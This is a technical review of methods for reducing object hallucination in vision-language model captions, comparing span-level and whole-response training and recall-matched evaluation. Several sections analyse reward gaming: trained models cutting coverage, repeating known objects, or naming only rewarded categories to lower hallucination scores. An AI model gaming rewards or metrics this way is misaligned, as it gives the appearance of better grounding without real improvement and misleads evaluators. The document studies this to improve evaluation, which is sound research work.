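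Smaller units don't always help. When Long and colleagues assigned credit to individual objects instead of sub-sentences, training became unstable, and hallucination rose along with coverage. They suspect that units this small break up the meaning of a sentence. When they gave the whole answer a single reward, penalising its hallucination rate made the model mention far fewer objects, while rewarding a combination of accuracy and coverage raised hallucination to 17 percent.

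Text-only evidence points the other way. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise only the tokens responsible for an error, such as the wrong percentage in a sentence about revenue. On financial questions, 92.5 percent of their model's answers were free of hallucination, compared with 82.4 percent when they penalised the whole false claim. Penalising the whole claim also made the answers less informative. In the photograph example, SCAPO penalises "plate" together with "fork", and BALTO's results suggest that this is a disadvantage. But while the error is easy to isolate if "fork" should be "spoon", the whole clause "and a fork lies beside the plate" has to be removed if there is no cutlery.

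### The effect of the labels

Long and colleagues compared COCO and DOPA labels by running SCAPO once with each, so only the labels differed. They measured the results on AMBER and, with both sets of labels, on images outside the training data. "Wrong" is the share of object mentions that are false.

| Training | COCO labels: wrong (%) | COCO labels: coverage (%) | DOPA labels: wrong (%) | DOPA labels: coverage (%) |
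|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 64.3 | 11.8 | 50.5 |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 13.9 | 78.8 | 11.6 | 52.0 |
| SCAPO with DOPA labels | 13.4 | 73.7 | 9.4 | 69.6 |

Training with COCO labels raised coverage of COCO's categories by 14.5 points but coverage of the larger vocabulary by only 1.5, so the model learned to mention the objects that the reward counted. This is less surprising given that SCAPO penalizes parts that mention only objects outside the vocabulary. For example, a plate is not a COCO category, so a part whose only object is a plate is treated as "no object" and loses 0.1 even if the plate is in the image.

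The same effect probably inflates the result for DOPA. Coverage rose by 19.1 points when measured with DOPA's vocabulary but by only 9.2 points with AMBER's independent annotations. The smaller figure better reflects how much more the model describes and is still a substantial gain.

Incorrect labels are another concern, because if DOPA wrongly records an object as absent, the reward for a true part changes from +1 to −1. In the text-only BALTO experiments, Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels. Ignoring 20 percent of the hallucinated tokens lowered the share of error-free answers from 92.5 to 87.5 percent, and marking 20 percent of the true tokens as hallucinated lowered it to 76.5 percent. This suggests that a labeller with a high false alarm rate would be a poor source of rewards. Fewer than 3 percent of the tokens were hallucinated to begin with, so the second change affected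 many more tokens, and the test doesn't show that each false alarm does more damage than each missed error.

### Ways to earn the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever raises the reward, including things its designers didn't intend. FGAIF's formula only subtracts, so including a correct sub-sentence scores no better than leaving it out, and the easiest way to avoid penalties is to make fewer claims. Jing and Du don't report coverage, but FGAIF's descriptions are about as long as those from earlier training of the same LLaVA model with whole-answer rewards (60.2 compared with 58.8), so the finer penalties at least didn't make them shorter.

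In the BALTO experiments, informativeness on the financial questions fell from 57.9 to 36.1 percent of the untrained model's level when true tokens got no reward. A fixed reward of +1 for each true token raised it to 77.4 percent, but only 49.6 percent of answers were free of hallucination. BALTO avoids both problems by giving the true tokens in an answer as much total reward as it subtracts for the false ones. An answer without errors therefore gets no reward, so the model gains nothing by padding it with safe facts.

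SCAPO keeps a fixed reward of +1 for true parts but gives it only for new objects. A model therefore can't increase its reward by repeating that there is a table, and the list of synonyms prevents it from being rewarded separately for a "couch" and a "sofa". Giving the full reward for repeated objects raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 33.3 to 37.5 percent. Removing the penalty for parts without objects raised it to 34.4 percent, and letting true objects offset false ones left it unchanged. These differences amount to at most four of 96 answers, so they are weak evidence for the details of the formula.

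SCAPO still encourages guesses that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to there being a cup in the background. A part that mentions only the cup has an expected reward of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This is better than repeating a known object if $p$ is above 0.5, and better than naming no object if $p$ is above 0.45. A stricter model would need a larger $r_h$. With $r_h=3$, for example, mentioning the cup would be better than repeating a known object only if $p$ were above 0.75.

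The incentive reverses once a part contains a new true object. Naming a second object earns nothing more because the reward is capped, but if that object is false, the reward drops from +1 to −1. The safest style is therefore a series of short parts that each name one obvious object. DOPA's vocabulary also includes scenery such as sky and grass, which is easy to recognise but earns as much as a small object that is hard to spot. A higher coverage score can therefore come partly from naming more obvious objects.

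### Details that ride along with a true object

SCAPO's reward depends only on objects. In the original broccoli caption, "A man in a blue shirt stands in front of a table" names three true objects, so if it were a separate part, every token in it would get +1. Training would then make "blue" and "in front of" more likely at that point, although both are wrong. A false object outside the 160 labels also gets +1 if it is in the same part as a true one. This gap matters because more than half of the human corrections in RLHF-V concerned something other than a wrong object.

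The reinforcement does not necessarily make the model worse overall. If the model sometimes writes "white" and sometimes "blue", both get +1 and the effects roughly cancel, so chance and the reference term determine how often it writes each. Tests that cover more than objects are mildly reassuring. On MMHal-Bench, which includes questions about attributes, counts and positions, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6 to 33.3 percent, a difference of six answers. On FaithScore, where a language model checks each atomic fact in a description, training made the model more accurate, and it stated about as many facts as before. Neither result separates attributes from objects, so accuracy on attributes could still have fallen while accuracy on objects improved.

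FGAIF does check attributes and relations, and removing the reward model for either one raised its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by eight or nine points. But its labels depend on how accurately LLaVA-1.5 itself identifies what is in an image. If LLaVA-1.5 labels a white shirt as blue, the reward model learns to accept the error. A practical compromise would be to keep SCAPO's table for objects and give no positive reward to tokens that describe attributes or relations unless they have been checked.

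### Errors that start earlier

Later parts of a description are more often wrong. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) finds that in LLaVA-1.5 captions, 4.1 percent of object mentions in the first claim are false, compared with 17.9 percent from the fourth claim onwards. Length alone may not be the cause. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) changed the image or the preceding text and found that hallucinations then appeared earlier. It attributes them to the model's tendency to keep the answer coherent and complete.

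Some errors follow directly from earlier ones. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls these snowball hallucinations, as when a model invents a bridge and then describes its handrails. When Peng and colleagues removed false objects from the second sentence of a description, the following sentences contained fewer false objects and more true ones.

SCAPO passes no reward from one part to another, so the handrails send no blame back to the bridge. In this case that hardly matters, because the bridge is itself a false object and gets −1 where it appears. The problem is earlier text that passes the check but makes a later error hard to avoid. Suppose the only utensil in the photograph is a spoon, and the model writes:

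> Three utensils lie on the table, a fork, a knife, and a spoon.

If each comma ends a part, the rewards are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The first part is rewarded for the table, so the word "three" is rewarded too. Once the model has written "three", it can hardly finish the list without inventing something. The penalties on "fork" and "knife" might teach it to invent other utensils instead, or to stop the list early, but they don't discourage it from writing "three", which led to the errors.

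The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives each token the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones. If the four parts of a sentence had rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the first part would get $1-1-1+1=0$ without normalisation. The simple sentence "A spoon lies on the table" would get +1, so the model would learn to prefer it. In mathematics, the step-by-step version did better than one reward per answer.

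Passing blame back can also take reward away from correct parts of a caption. In the earlier caption with the man and the fork, the sums are +1, 0 and −1. The plate of broccoli loses its entire reward because a fork came after it, even though mentioning the plate probably did little to cause the error. The parts of a caption depend on each other much less than the steps of a proof, where a wrong step usually spoils the steps that depend on it. This is a good argument for using SCAPO's local rewards by default.

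For captions for scientific figures, whose parts share context, Kim and colleagues gave half the weight to each part's own advantage and half to the advantage of the whole answer. In blind comparisons by GPT-4o, this blend won more often than it lost against purely local credit, by 11 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 18 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Against whole-answer credit, the margins were 11 and 9 points. GPT-4o compared the captions only with human-written text, so the results reflect overall quality more than hallucination.

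A more selective approach would estimate which earlier words made the error likely. PPO's critic is meant to do this, but critics are hard to train on long texts with few rewards. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) makes the task easier by showing the critic other answers to the same problem along with their rewards. SCAPO already samples eight descriptions of each image and scores every part, so it produces the kind of data such a critic would need.

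## Checking whether the model sees better or mentions less

A model can lower its CHAIR scores substantially by mentioning fewer objects. For example, suppose a model describes 100 images in four sentences each. The images contain 500 objects in total, and each correct mention names a different object.

| Sentence | True objects | False objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 |
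| 4 | 40 | 26 |

Over all four sentences, CHAIRi is 60/460, or 13.0 percent, and coverage is 80 percent. If the model stops after the second sentence, CHAIRi drops to 14/314, or 4.5 percent, and coverage to 60 percent. The hallucination rate falls by about two thirds, although the model sees no better than before. A model that kept writing four sentences but left out 41 of the 60 false objects would also reach 4.5 percent, with coverage still at 80 percent, so CHAIRi alone can't distinguish the two cases.

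### The pattern without any training

Methods that only change how a finished model picks its words show this trade-off. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, ran six of them on three 7-billion-parameter models and measured both hallucination and coverage. On LLaVA-1.5, the method that lowered CHAIRs the most, from 46.6 to 31.0 percent, also lowered recall from 79.6 to 68.6 percent. Another method raised recall to 82.2 percent and CHAIRs to 56.2 percent. For LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between CHAIRs and recall was 0.73. With only about seven data points, the result for one model could be chance, but the other two models showed the same tendency.

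The clearest exception is a method called AFTER, which slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER, from 31.3 to 30.3 percent, while raising coverage from 48.7 to 51.4. But part of AFTER had been fitted on AMBER data, so this is not a fair test.

Fazli and colleagues also tested the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that a model can't answer from the text alone. No method improved the overall score on more than one of the three models. In the category for fine visual detail, only two of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one point. Each category has 250 questions, so many of the individual changes are probably noise, but there is no sign of generally better vision.

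### Training the decision to stop

A model ends its answer by producing an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) argues that ordinary training data teach models to produce it too late. The detailed descriptions used to train LLaVA draw on human annotations and expert vision models, so they can contain details that LLaVA's own encoder can't make out. A model that learns to write descriptions of the same length may run out of details it can make out and invent others.

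Their experiments suggest that LLaVA-1.5 can detect, to some extent, when it has nothing left to describe. Adding noise to the image, which leaves less to describe, made EOS more likely at the end of a sentence. Adding a second image, or hiding the beginning of the description from the model, made EOS less likely.

Ordinary training works against this tendency. Wherever the training text continues, the loss lowers the score of EOS in proportion to its current probability, so it pushes hardest exactly where the model was most inclined to stop. The EOS method removes that push by leaving the token out of the calculation at those positions. With $z_j$ for the score of token $j$, the probability of the correct next token $y$ becomes

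$$p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j\neq\text{EOS}}e^{z_j}}$$

The loss is unchanged at the point where the training text ends, so the model still learns to stop there. The method needs no hallucination labels or preference pairs.

After one pass of training on 23,000 detailed descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 wrote about a fifth less. CHAIRs fell from 50.0 to 40.2 percent, while recall fell only from 77.1 to 75.7 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning did not lower hallucination, and cutting captions short gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and recall. Of the objects that the original model mentioned and the trained model left out, 72 percent were hallucinated.

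The loss of recall varies between models. MiniGPT-v2 lost none, while the original LLaVA lost almost eight points and its CHAIRi fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 percent. Still, if a change to one token's training can remove a fifth of the hallucinated captions, anyone who claims that a method improves grounding should have to show that it beats this change.

### Stopping the untrained model at the same recall

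*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) turns this into a test for trained models. It compares a trained model with its base model after making the base model stop early enough to match the trained model's recall. Any remaining advantage can't come from this kind of earlier stopping.

The control adds a single number $b$ to the score of EOS at every step. Suppose that at the end of a sentence the base model gives EOS a probability of 0.05 and the most likely token 0.80. That token is 16 times as likely as EOS, and $\log 16$ is about 2.8. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, any bias of 2.8 or more therefore ends the caption there. Until it stops, the biased model produces the same text as the unbiased one, so a program can use little compute to work out from one finished unbiased caption where each positive bias would have cut it.

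Lee chooses the bias on half of the images, so that the base model's recall matches the trained model's, and compares hallucination on the other half. The procedure repeats this over five random splits, in both directions. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model, $\pi$ for the trained one, $H$ for the hallucination rate and $R$ for recall. $S_0(r)$ is the base model's hallucination rate when the bias has brought its recall down to $r$. Then

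$$\Delta_{\text{raw}}=H(\pi_0)-H(\pi),\qquad \Delta_S=S_0\big(R(\pi)\big)-H(\pi),\qquad s=1-\frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

Papers usually report the raw gain $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$. $\Delta_S$ is the gain that remains at equal recall, and the stopping share $s$ is the fraction of the raw gain that early stopping reproduces.

Take RLAIF-V, one of four publicly released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Lee tested. On 500 COCO images, the base model has a CHAIRi of 14.39 percent and a recall of 80.5. RLAIF-V has a CHAIRi of 3.39 and a recall of 68.4, so the raw gain is 10.99 points (from unrounded figures). When the base model stops early enough to have a recall of 68.4 as well, its CHAIRi is about 7.64. The remaining gain is 4.25 points, and the stopping share is

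$$s=1-\frac{4.25}{10.99}=0.61$$

The table shows results for the three models with a large raw gain. The second COCO set has 500 different images, and the last column matches the number of words in the captions instead of recall.

| Model | Raw gain, CHAIRi | Remaining gain | Stopping share (%) | Second COCO set (%) | AMBER (%) | Matched length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 10.99 | 4.25 | 61 | 58 | 20 | 0 |
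| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77 | 61 | 64 | 14 |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86 | 74 | 103 | 22 |

For three of the four models, the untrained model can therefore achieve between 58 and 86 percent of the CHAIRi gain on COCO images. The fourth model, HA-DPO, had a raw gain of only 2.32 points, too small for its share to be meaningful (the 95 percent interval runs from −432 to 897 percent). Its remaining gain was not distinguishable from zero.

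RLAIF-V does much better on AMBER because its coverage there fell by only 1.8 points, compared with 12.1 points of recall on COCO. The base model hardly has to stop earlier to match that coverage, so stopping early explains little of RLAIF-V's result on AMBER. RLAIF-V may have dropped objects from CHAIR's short list of categories while still naming other things that AMBER's annotators recorded. CSR's 103 percent means the shortened base model did slightly better than CSR. The stopping share varies too much between benchmarks to be a fixed property of a model.

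Comparing the models at matched length instead of matched recall would have missed nearly all of this. RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than the base model (93 words compared with 90) but names fewer different categories of object in each (2.2 compared with 3.2). Researchers often check that their model's answers haven't become shorter, but that doesn't show whether the answers mention fewer objects.

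### What the remaining gain consists of

Another weakness of CHAIRi is that it counts repeated mentions. If a caption mentions a table three times and an invented fork once, its CHAIRi is 1/4, but half of the distinct objects it names are false. On the COCO images, 57 to 65 percent of object mentions were repeats. At equal recall, CHAIR-DPO's captions had 5.9 object mentions and the shortened base captions had 4.2, so some of CHAIR-DPO's remaining gain could come from naming the same true objects more often.

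CHAIRs counts captions instead of mentions, so repetition doesn't dilute it. It was 47.2 percent for the base model. RLAIF-V's was 14.8 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for the base model's captions shortened to equal recall. The corresponding figures were 14.0 and 18.6 percent for CHAIR-DPO, and 21.0 and 20.0 percent for CSR. The same formula gives stopping shares of 77, 86 and 104 percent, all higher than before. But the shortened captions have fewer chances to go wrong because they are shorter than the trained models' captions, so this comparison probably errs in the other direction, overstating the stopping share.

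Lee also combined precision and recall into an F1 score over the different objects in each caption. None of the four trained models improved significantly on this score, and CSR got worse on the second set of images.

To see whether the training had changed how the models use the image, Lee had each model score the object words in the base model's captions. RLAIF-V had lowered the log-probability of hallucinated objects by 4.2 more than that of real ones. With a different image in the prompt, this gap shrank to 0.85, so most of RLAIF-V's preference for real objects depends on the image. CHAIR-DPO's gap was only 0.5 and was the same with the wrong image, and CSR and HA-DPO showed no positive dependence on the image either. The RLAIF-V result is the best evidence in the study that one of the models sees better, or at least makes better use of what it sees. The test doesn't rule out a smaller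 improvement in the others, since it only covers captions that the base model wrote.

A concurrent study by Bu and Gao (2026), *What Does Anti-Hallucination Training Buy?*, reached a compatible result with a different method. According to Lee, they cut the base model's captions to match the trained model's recall, then measured how many of the remaining removals of hallucinated objects a small frozen probe could reproduce, beyond what deleting objects at random from similar positions would achieve. If such a probe can find the false objects, simple pruning of the base model's captions would have been enough to remove them. The probe accounted for the smallest share of the removals in RLAIF-V, the model that kept the most in Lee's test.

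### Making the trained models write more

If the trained models had only learned to stop sooner, making their captions longer should restore the lost recall. Lee tested this by applying a negative bias of up to 10 to EOS, which makes it less likely and the captions longer. RLAIF-V recovered 2 percent of its lost recall, CHAIR-DPO 9 percent and CSR 4 percent. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words, but the number of categories they named rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. Across the three models, 94 to 96 percent of the added object mentions repeated something already named in the caption. For example, RLAIF-V added a sentence repeating that a bride and groom are enjoying their cake.

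Early stopping therefore closely matches the results of training but works differently, since the trained models keep writing and avoid naming new objects. The effect is strong for objects that the base model's caption names late. The three models dropped 3 to 7 percent of the true objects in the first third of the base model's list and 36 to 51 percent of those in the last third.

The base model's captions still name almost half of the true categories that the three trained models miss. Lee tried restoring them by adding a sentence for each object that the base model had named with enough confidence. For CHAIR-DPO, this raised recall on the second COCO set from 64.6 to 79.5 percent, but it also raised the share of distinct named objects that were false from 7.6 to 25.0 percent, close to the base model's 26.9. Fewer than half of the added objects were actually in the images. Leaving objects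 out was therefore often justified, and someone who relies on a description to cross a room may well prefer it. But a user can get much of the same caution by changing one number in the base model.

On yes/no questions, the equivalent of saying less is answering "no" more often. On POPE's random questions, RLAIF-V's accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 88.4 percent for the base model, and its share of "yes" answers was 33.5 percent, down from 40.6. When Lee shifted the base model's threshold to match each trained model's share of "yes" answers, the base model's accuracy came within 0.8 points of that trained model's on every set of questions.

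### How the tested models learned to say less

All four models were trained with DPO-style objectives on complete answers rather than a span-level loss, though some of their labels are finer-grained than whole answers.

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to the same prompt and have a language model split each into separate claims. An open vision-language model then judges each claim as a yes/no question, and an answer loses one point for each claim rejected. DPO trains on whole answers with different scores, so the loss doesn't use the labels' information about where the errors are.

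True claims also don't raise the score. An answer with two true claims beats one with ten true claims and one false one. The procedure excludes opinions and subjective remarks from the count, so they don't lower the score. To avoid a bias towards short answers, the researchers dropped pairs until the preferred and rejected answers differed by less than one word on average. This fits Lee's finding that RLAIF-V's captions kept their length but mentioned fewer objects. SCAPO addresses this kind of filler with a small penalty for sub-sentences without objects.

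*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) builds CHAIR-DPO's training pairs by sampling two answers and preferring the one with the lower CHAIRi, computed with an object detector that recognizes COCO's categories. Here too, an answer that names one obvious object scores a perfect 0 and is preferred to an answer with nine true objects and one false one. CHAIR-DPO is also trained on nearly the same measure that CHAIR uses to test it. On AMBER, lowering $\beta$ reduced the hallucination rate from 18.4 to 14.7 percent and coverage from 48.7 to 46.6 percent. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 35.0 percent and coverage of 51.7 percent.

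CSR has the model reward its own answers and corrects those rewards with CLIP. HA-DPO uses rejected answers with inserted hallucinations and adds an ordinary language-modelling term to DPO. HALVA trains on similar errors, but HA-DPO's loss compares whole answers.

The test therefore leaves open whether span-level training would do better, but it shows that labels on individual claims are not enough to protect coverage if the final score only counts mistakes.

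Coverage doesn't always fall with whole answers, either. In the comparison that Compagnoni and colleagues compiled for LLaVA-1.5-7B, MFPO, a DPO variant that adds a preference between images, lowered AMBER's hallucination rate from 35.0 to 22.5 percent and raised coverage from 51.7 to 55.7 percent. HALVA also raised coverage a little. Stopping earlier can't raise coverage, because it never adds an object. REVERSE lowered the hallucination rate to 10.2 percent, but its coverage was only 26.9 percent, about half the base model's.

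### How far the test reaches

All of Lee's results come from one 2023 base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding and one prompt asking for a detailed description. Both COCO sets come from the same collection, and the test covers only objects.

Biasing EOS is only one simple way to make a model more careful, and not always the best. When Lee asked the base model to describe the image briefly, CHAIRi fell to 11.46 percent with a recall of 79.0. At the same recall, the EOS bias gives 13.15 percent, although the difference between the two methods was statistically clear only on AMBER. Asking for a brief description reproduces about 27 percent of RLAIF-V's raw gain and lowers recall by 1.5 points. The remaining gain in Lee's test is therefore the part that the EOS bias fails to reproduce, and a better strategy might leave less.

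### What to report

A paper that claims to reduce hallucination in descriptions should give:

- Coverage or recall for the same answers as the hallucination rate, preferably on a set of objects that the training labels didn't use.
- The hallucination rate of the base model when it stops at the trained model's recall, and the remaining gain in points with an interval. The stopping share is useful as well, unless the raw gain is small.
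- The share of false objects among the different objects named, since repetition can lower CHAIRi.
- The average number of words and of different objects per answer. Length alone is a poor check.
- The share of yes answers next to accuracy on yes/no questions.
- Separate results for attributes and relations, which none of the recall-controlled figures cover.

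## Span-level and whole-response training compared

A clean test of span-level training would use the same starting model, labels and method of limiting drift, and change only whether the training signal applies to spans or to whole responses. On general images, the test of dense DPO on Muffin comes closest to this, and its two-point gain amounted to three answers out of 146. The comparisons with larger effects also vary other factors.

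### The models in each comparison

Sarkar and colleagues compared HALVA, their DPA-trained model, with two other models that start from LLaVA-1.5-7B. One is HA-DPO, from *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), which uses ordinary DPO on pairs of descriptions, one with hallucinations and one without. At first the two descriptions also differed in style, which could teach the model style instead of accuracy and make training unstable, so the final pairs use GPT-4's style for both. Their wording still differs throughout, so less cancels out of the loss than with HALVA's pairs, which differ only in the swapped phrases.

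The other model uses the EOS method, which only changes how a model learns to stop. This method uses no preference labels, so it shows what simple caution can achieve, and HA-DPO is the only example here of whole-response preference training.

Long and colleagues trained all their models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Plain DPO and its variants used fixed pairs of the model's own descriptions, judged by Qwen3.6-27B, which also filled in the DOPA table. With GRPO and two of its relatives, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, the model wrote new descriptions during training. These three were the only methods compared with SCAPO that used the same DOPA labels, but they gave each answer a single advantage.

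RLHF-V provides a third case. It starts from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, and puts extra weight on corrected segments.

### Hallucination

The figures below are only comparable between rows with the same base model. For Muffin, the starting point is the version with VQAv2 fine-tuning.

| Base model | Training | AMBER, answers with a hallucination (%) | CHAIRs (%) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) |
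|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 36.4 | 50.0 | 54 |
| | HA-DPO | 30.9 | 38.2 | 60 |
| | EOS | 22.7 | 40.2 | 59 |
| | HALVA | 32.2 | 41.4 | 54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 30.5 | 47.2 | 50 |
| | EOS | – | 36.8 | – |
| | HALVA | 30.4 | 45.4 | 45 |
| VILA-1.5-13B | None | 56.1 | 33.0 | 46 |
| | HALVA | 54.2 | 30.0 | 45 |
| Muffin-13B | None | 32.1 | – | – |
| | RLHF-V | 27.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | – | – | 39.6 |
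| | SCAPO | – | – | 33.3 |

HALVA's image descriptions contain hallucinations slightly more often than HA-DPO's. The difference is about 13 of AMBER's 1,004 images and 16 of CHAIR's 500, which could be chance. EOS hallucinates much less often than both on AMBER. These results give no reason to prefer the phrase-level loss if the only aim is to have fewer descriptions with an error.

On MMHal-Bench, HALVA's hallucination rate is the same as the base model's, while HA-DPO's and EOS's are five or six points higher. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so a gap of that size is within noise. An appendix table gives the base model's rate as 56 percent instead of 54.

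HALVA hardly improves the larger LLaVA's descriptions. It lowers CHAIRs by 1.8 points and the AMBER rate by 0.1, and neither change is statistically significant in Sarkar and colleagues' own test. EOS lowers CHAIRs by 10.4 points on the same model, so there was room to improve.

HALVA does much better on AMBER's yes/no questions. Its F1 at 7 billion parameters is 83.4, compared with 78.1 for HA-DPO, 75.6 for EOS and 74.7 before training. The gain comes from questions about the existence of objects (83.3 to 93.3) and about attributes (64.6 to 77.1). On relations, HALVA's score fell from 65.6 to 63.1, while those of HA-DPO and EOS rose to about 69. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 28.5 points on relations, so the smaller model's drop is probably not inherent in the loss function.

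### Coverage

Long and colleagues combine the two sides of a description in a caption score. With $h$ for the share of object mentions that are wrong and $c$ for coverage, it is the harmonic mean

$$\text{caption score}=\frac{2(1-h)\,c}{(1-h)+c}$$

They report only this score for the whole-response methods, but the score restricts coverage to a range. The ranges in the table assume that these models got no more mentions wrong than the untrained model did (4.9 percent). The table's figures for the LLaVA and VILA models come from applying the same formula to Sarkar and colleagues' AMBER results.

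| Base model | Training | AMBER coverage (%) | AMBER caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 51.0 | 65.7 |
| | HA-DPO | 49.8 | 64.9 |
| | EOS | 49.1 | 64.7 |
| | HALVA | 53.0 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 51.9 | 66.7 |
| | HALVA | 52.6 | 67.4 |
| VILA-1.5-13B | None | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| | HALVA | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| Muffin-13B | None | 48.3 | – |
| | RLHF-V | 46.1 | – |
| | CHiP | 45.3 | – |
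| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 64.0 | 76.5 |
| | DPO | 64–66 | 77.7 |
| | OPA-DPO | 51–53 | 67.8 |
| | GRPO | 54–55 | 69.9 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 52–53 | 68.3 |
| | DAPO | 44–45 | 61.1 |
| | SCAPO | 73.2 | 82.8 |

Of the three methods tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B, only HALVA makes the model mention more of the image than it did before training. The gain is just two points, but it means that stopping earlier cannot fully explain the lower hallucination rate. For HA-DPO, Lee found no clear gain after matching recall.

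SCAPO's advantage is much larger and lies almost entirely in coverage, which rose while the share of wrong object mentions hardly changed. In the GRPO family, coverage fell. When asked for a detailed description, the untrained model stated an average of 41.6 separate facts, the GRPO model 31.7 and the DAPO model 24.3. The SCAPO model stated about as many as the untrained model. The three whole-response models' statements were accurate, but training had clearly taught them to make fewer of them.

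This difference looks especially bad under the caption score because, at the untrained model's values, one point of coverage changes the score about 2.2 times as much as one point of wrong mentions. EOS therefore scores worst of the LLaVA models, even though it has by far the fewest descriptions with an error. That ranking might be reasonable for people who use descriptions to search a photo collection, but probably not for those who rely on them to cross a street.

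Two results don't fit the idea that span-level training protects coverage and whole-response training reduces it. The first is from whole-response training with plain DPO on Qwen2.5-VL, which slightly improved the AMBER caption score. On COCO images scored with DOPA's larger vocabulary, it raised the caption score from 64.2 to 70.0. Even with no wrong mentions, a score of 70.0 requires coverage of at least 53.8 percent, so the training increased the model's coverage, which was 50.5 percent before.

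The second is RLHF-V, which has a coverage of 46.1 percent, compared with 53.0 for HALVA. Most of that gap comes from the base model, since Fu and colleagues list the fine-tuned Muffin at 48.3 percent. But RLHF-V still lost about two points of coverage, slightly more than EOS lost on LLaVA, even though it gives extra weight to corrected segments. CHiP, which combines whole-answer and finer terms, lost three points on the same base model while cutting the hallucination rate to 17.6 percent. The figures for Muffin and RLHF-V may come from slightly different test set-ups, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

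A plausible reason is that RLHF-V's corrections fix what the model wrote and rarely add what it left out. Such pairs train the model to avoid some wrong mentions but do little to encourage naming more objects. SCAPO rewards parts of a sentence that name a new true object and no false one, and this incentive may matter more for coverage than how finely the training signal is divided.

### General ability

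Sarkar and colleagues argue that whole-response losses weaken abilities a model already had. The next table covers four general tests: short questions about images (VQAv2), questions about text in images (TextVQA), and two mixed tests, MM-Vet and the perception part of MME (scored out of 2,000).

| Base model | Training | VQAv2 | TextVQA | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 78.5 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 1,511 |
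| | HA-DPO | 77.6 | 56.7 | 30.7 | 1,503 |
| | EOS | 77.6 | 55.2 | 31.4 | 1,424 |
| | HALVA | 78.5 | 58.2 | 32.1 | 1,527 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 80.0 | 61.2 | 36.1 | 1,530 |
| | HALVA | 80.0 | 61.2 | 37.8 | 1,544 |
| VILA-1.5-13B | None | 82.8 | 65.0 | 44.3 | 1,570 |
| | HALVA | 82.8 | 64.8 | 44.3 | 1,576 |
| Muffin-13B | VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 80.0 | – | – | – |
| | Ordinary DPO | 80.0 | – | – | – |
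| | Dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 80.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | – | – | 65.9 | 1,718 |
| | SCAPO | – | – | 66.0 | 1,728 |

HALVA stays at the base model's level throughout. HA-DPO loses 0.9 points on VQAv2 and 1.6 on TextVQA, and EOS loses more on TextVQA and MME. VQAv2 has over 107,000 questions, so the losses on it are unlikely to be due to chance. HA-DPO's loss on TextVQA only just passes Sarkar and colleagues' significance test, which accounts for the sampling error of only one of the two models. But both models answered the same 5,000 questions, and a paired test would find the gap significant if they disagreed on fewer than about 29 percent of them, as two models this closely related probably did. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so none of its differences for the LLaVA models mean much.

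The loss of ability is therefore probably real, but small for HA-DPO. The losses are larger for EOS, but it fine-tunes only on long descriptions, which may well make a model worse at short answers, so its losses are not evidence about whole-response preferences.

Muffin is the only base model in the table with results for both whole-response and span-weighted training on the same pairs, and it scored 80.0 on VQAv2 with either loss. This is a narrow test because the model had just been fine-tuned on VQAv2. On a GPT-4-graded benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that the full RLHF-V recipe raised Muffin's conversation score from 89.3 to 93.1 but lowered its scores for detailed description (79.7 to 75.3) and complex reasoning (97.7 to 91.6). They don't report these scores for ordinary DPO, so the drops might come from the pairs, the fine-tuning or the loss.

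SCAPO also kept its base model's abilities. In addition to the results in the table, its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, stayed at 53.8, and its score on the stricter version of MMBench, another general test, fell from 84.8 to 84.4. Long and colleagues did not run these tests on their whole-response models.

They did test those models on yes/no questions. Plain DPO, which had improved the descriptions, lowered accuracy on AMBER's questions from 83.9 to 71.8 percent. GRPO, which had made the descriptions much less detailed, left accuracy almost unchanged at 83.8 percent. A multimodal variant of DPO that also uses image preferences lowered it by only one point. So whole-response training does not always cause a large drop.

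### Describing the image before answering

SCAPO's accuracy on the same questions is 87.4 percent, 3.5 points above the untrained model. But SCAPO first describes the image and then answers with that description in its prompt. When Long and colleagues had the untrained model do the same, its accuracy rose to 86.9 percent, so the training itself adds only half a point.

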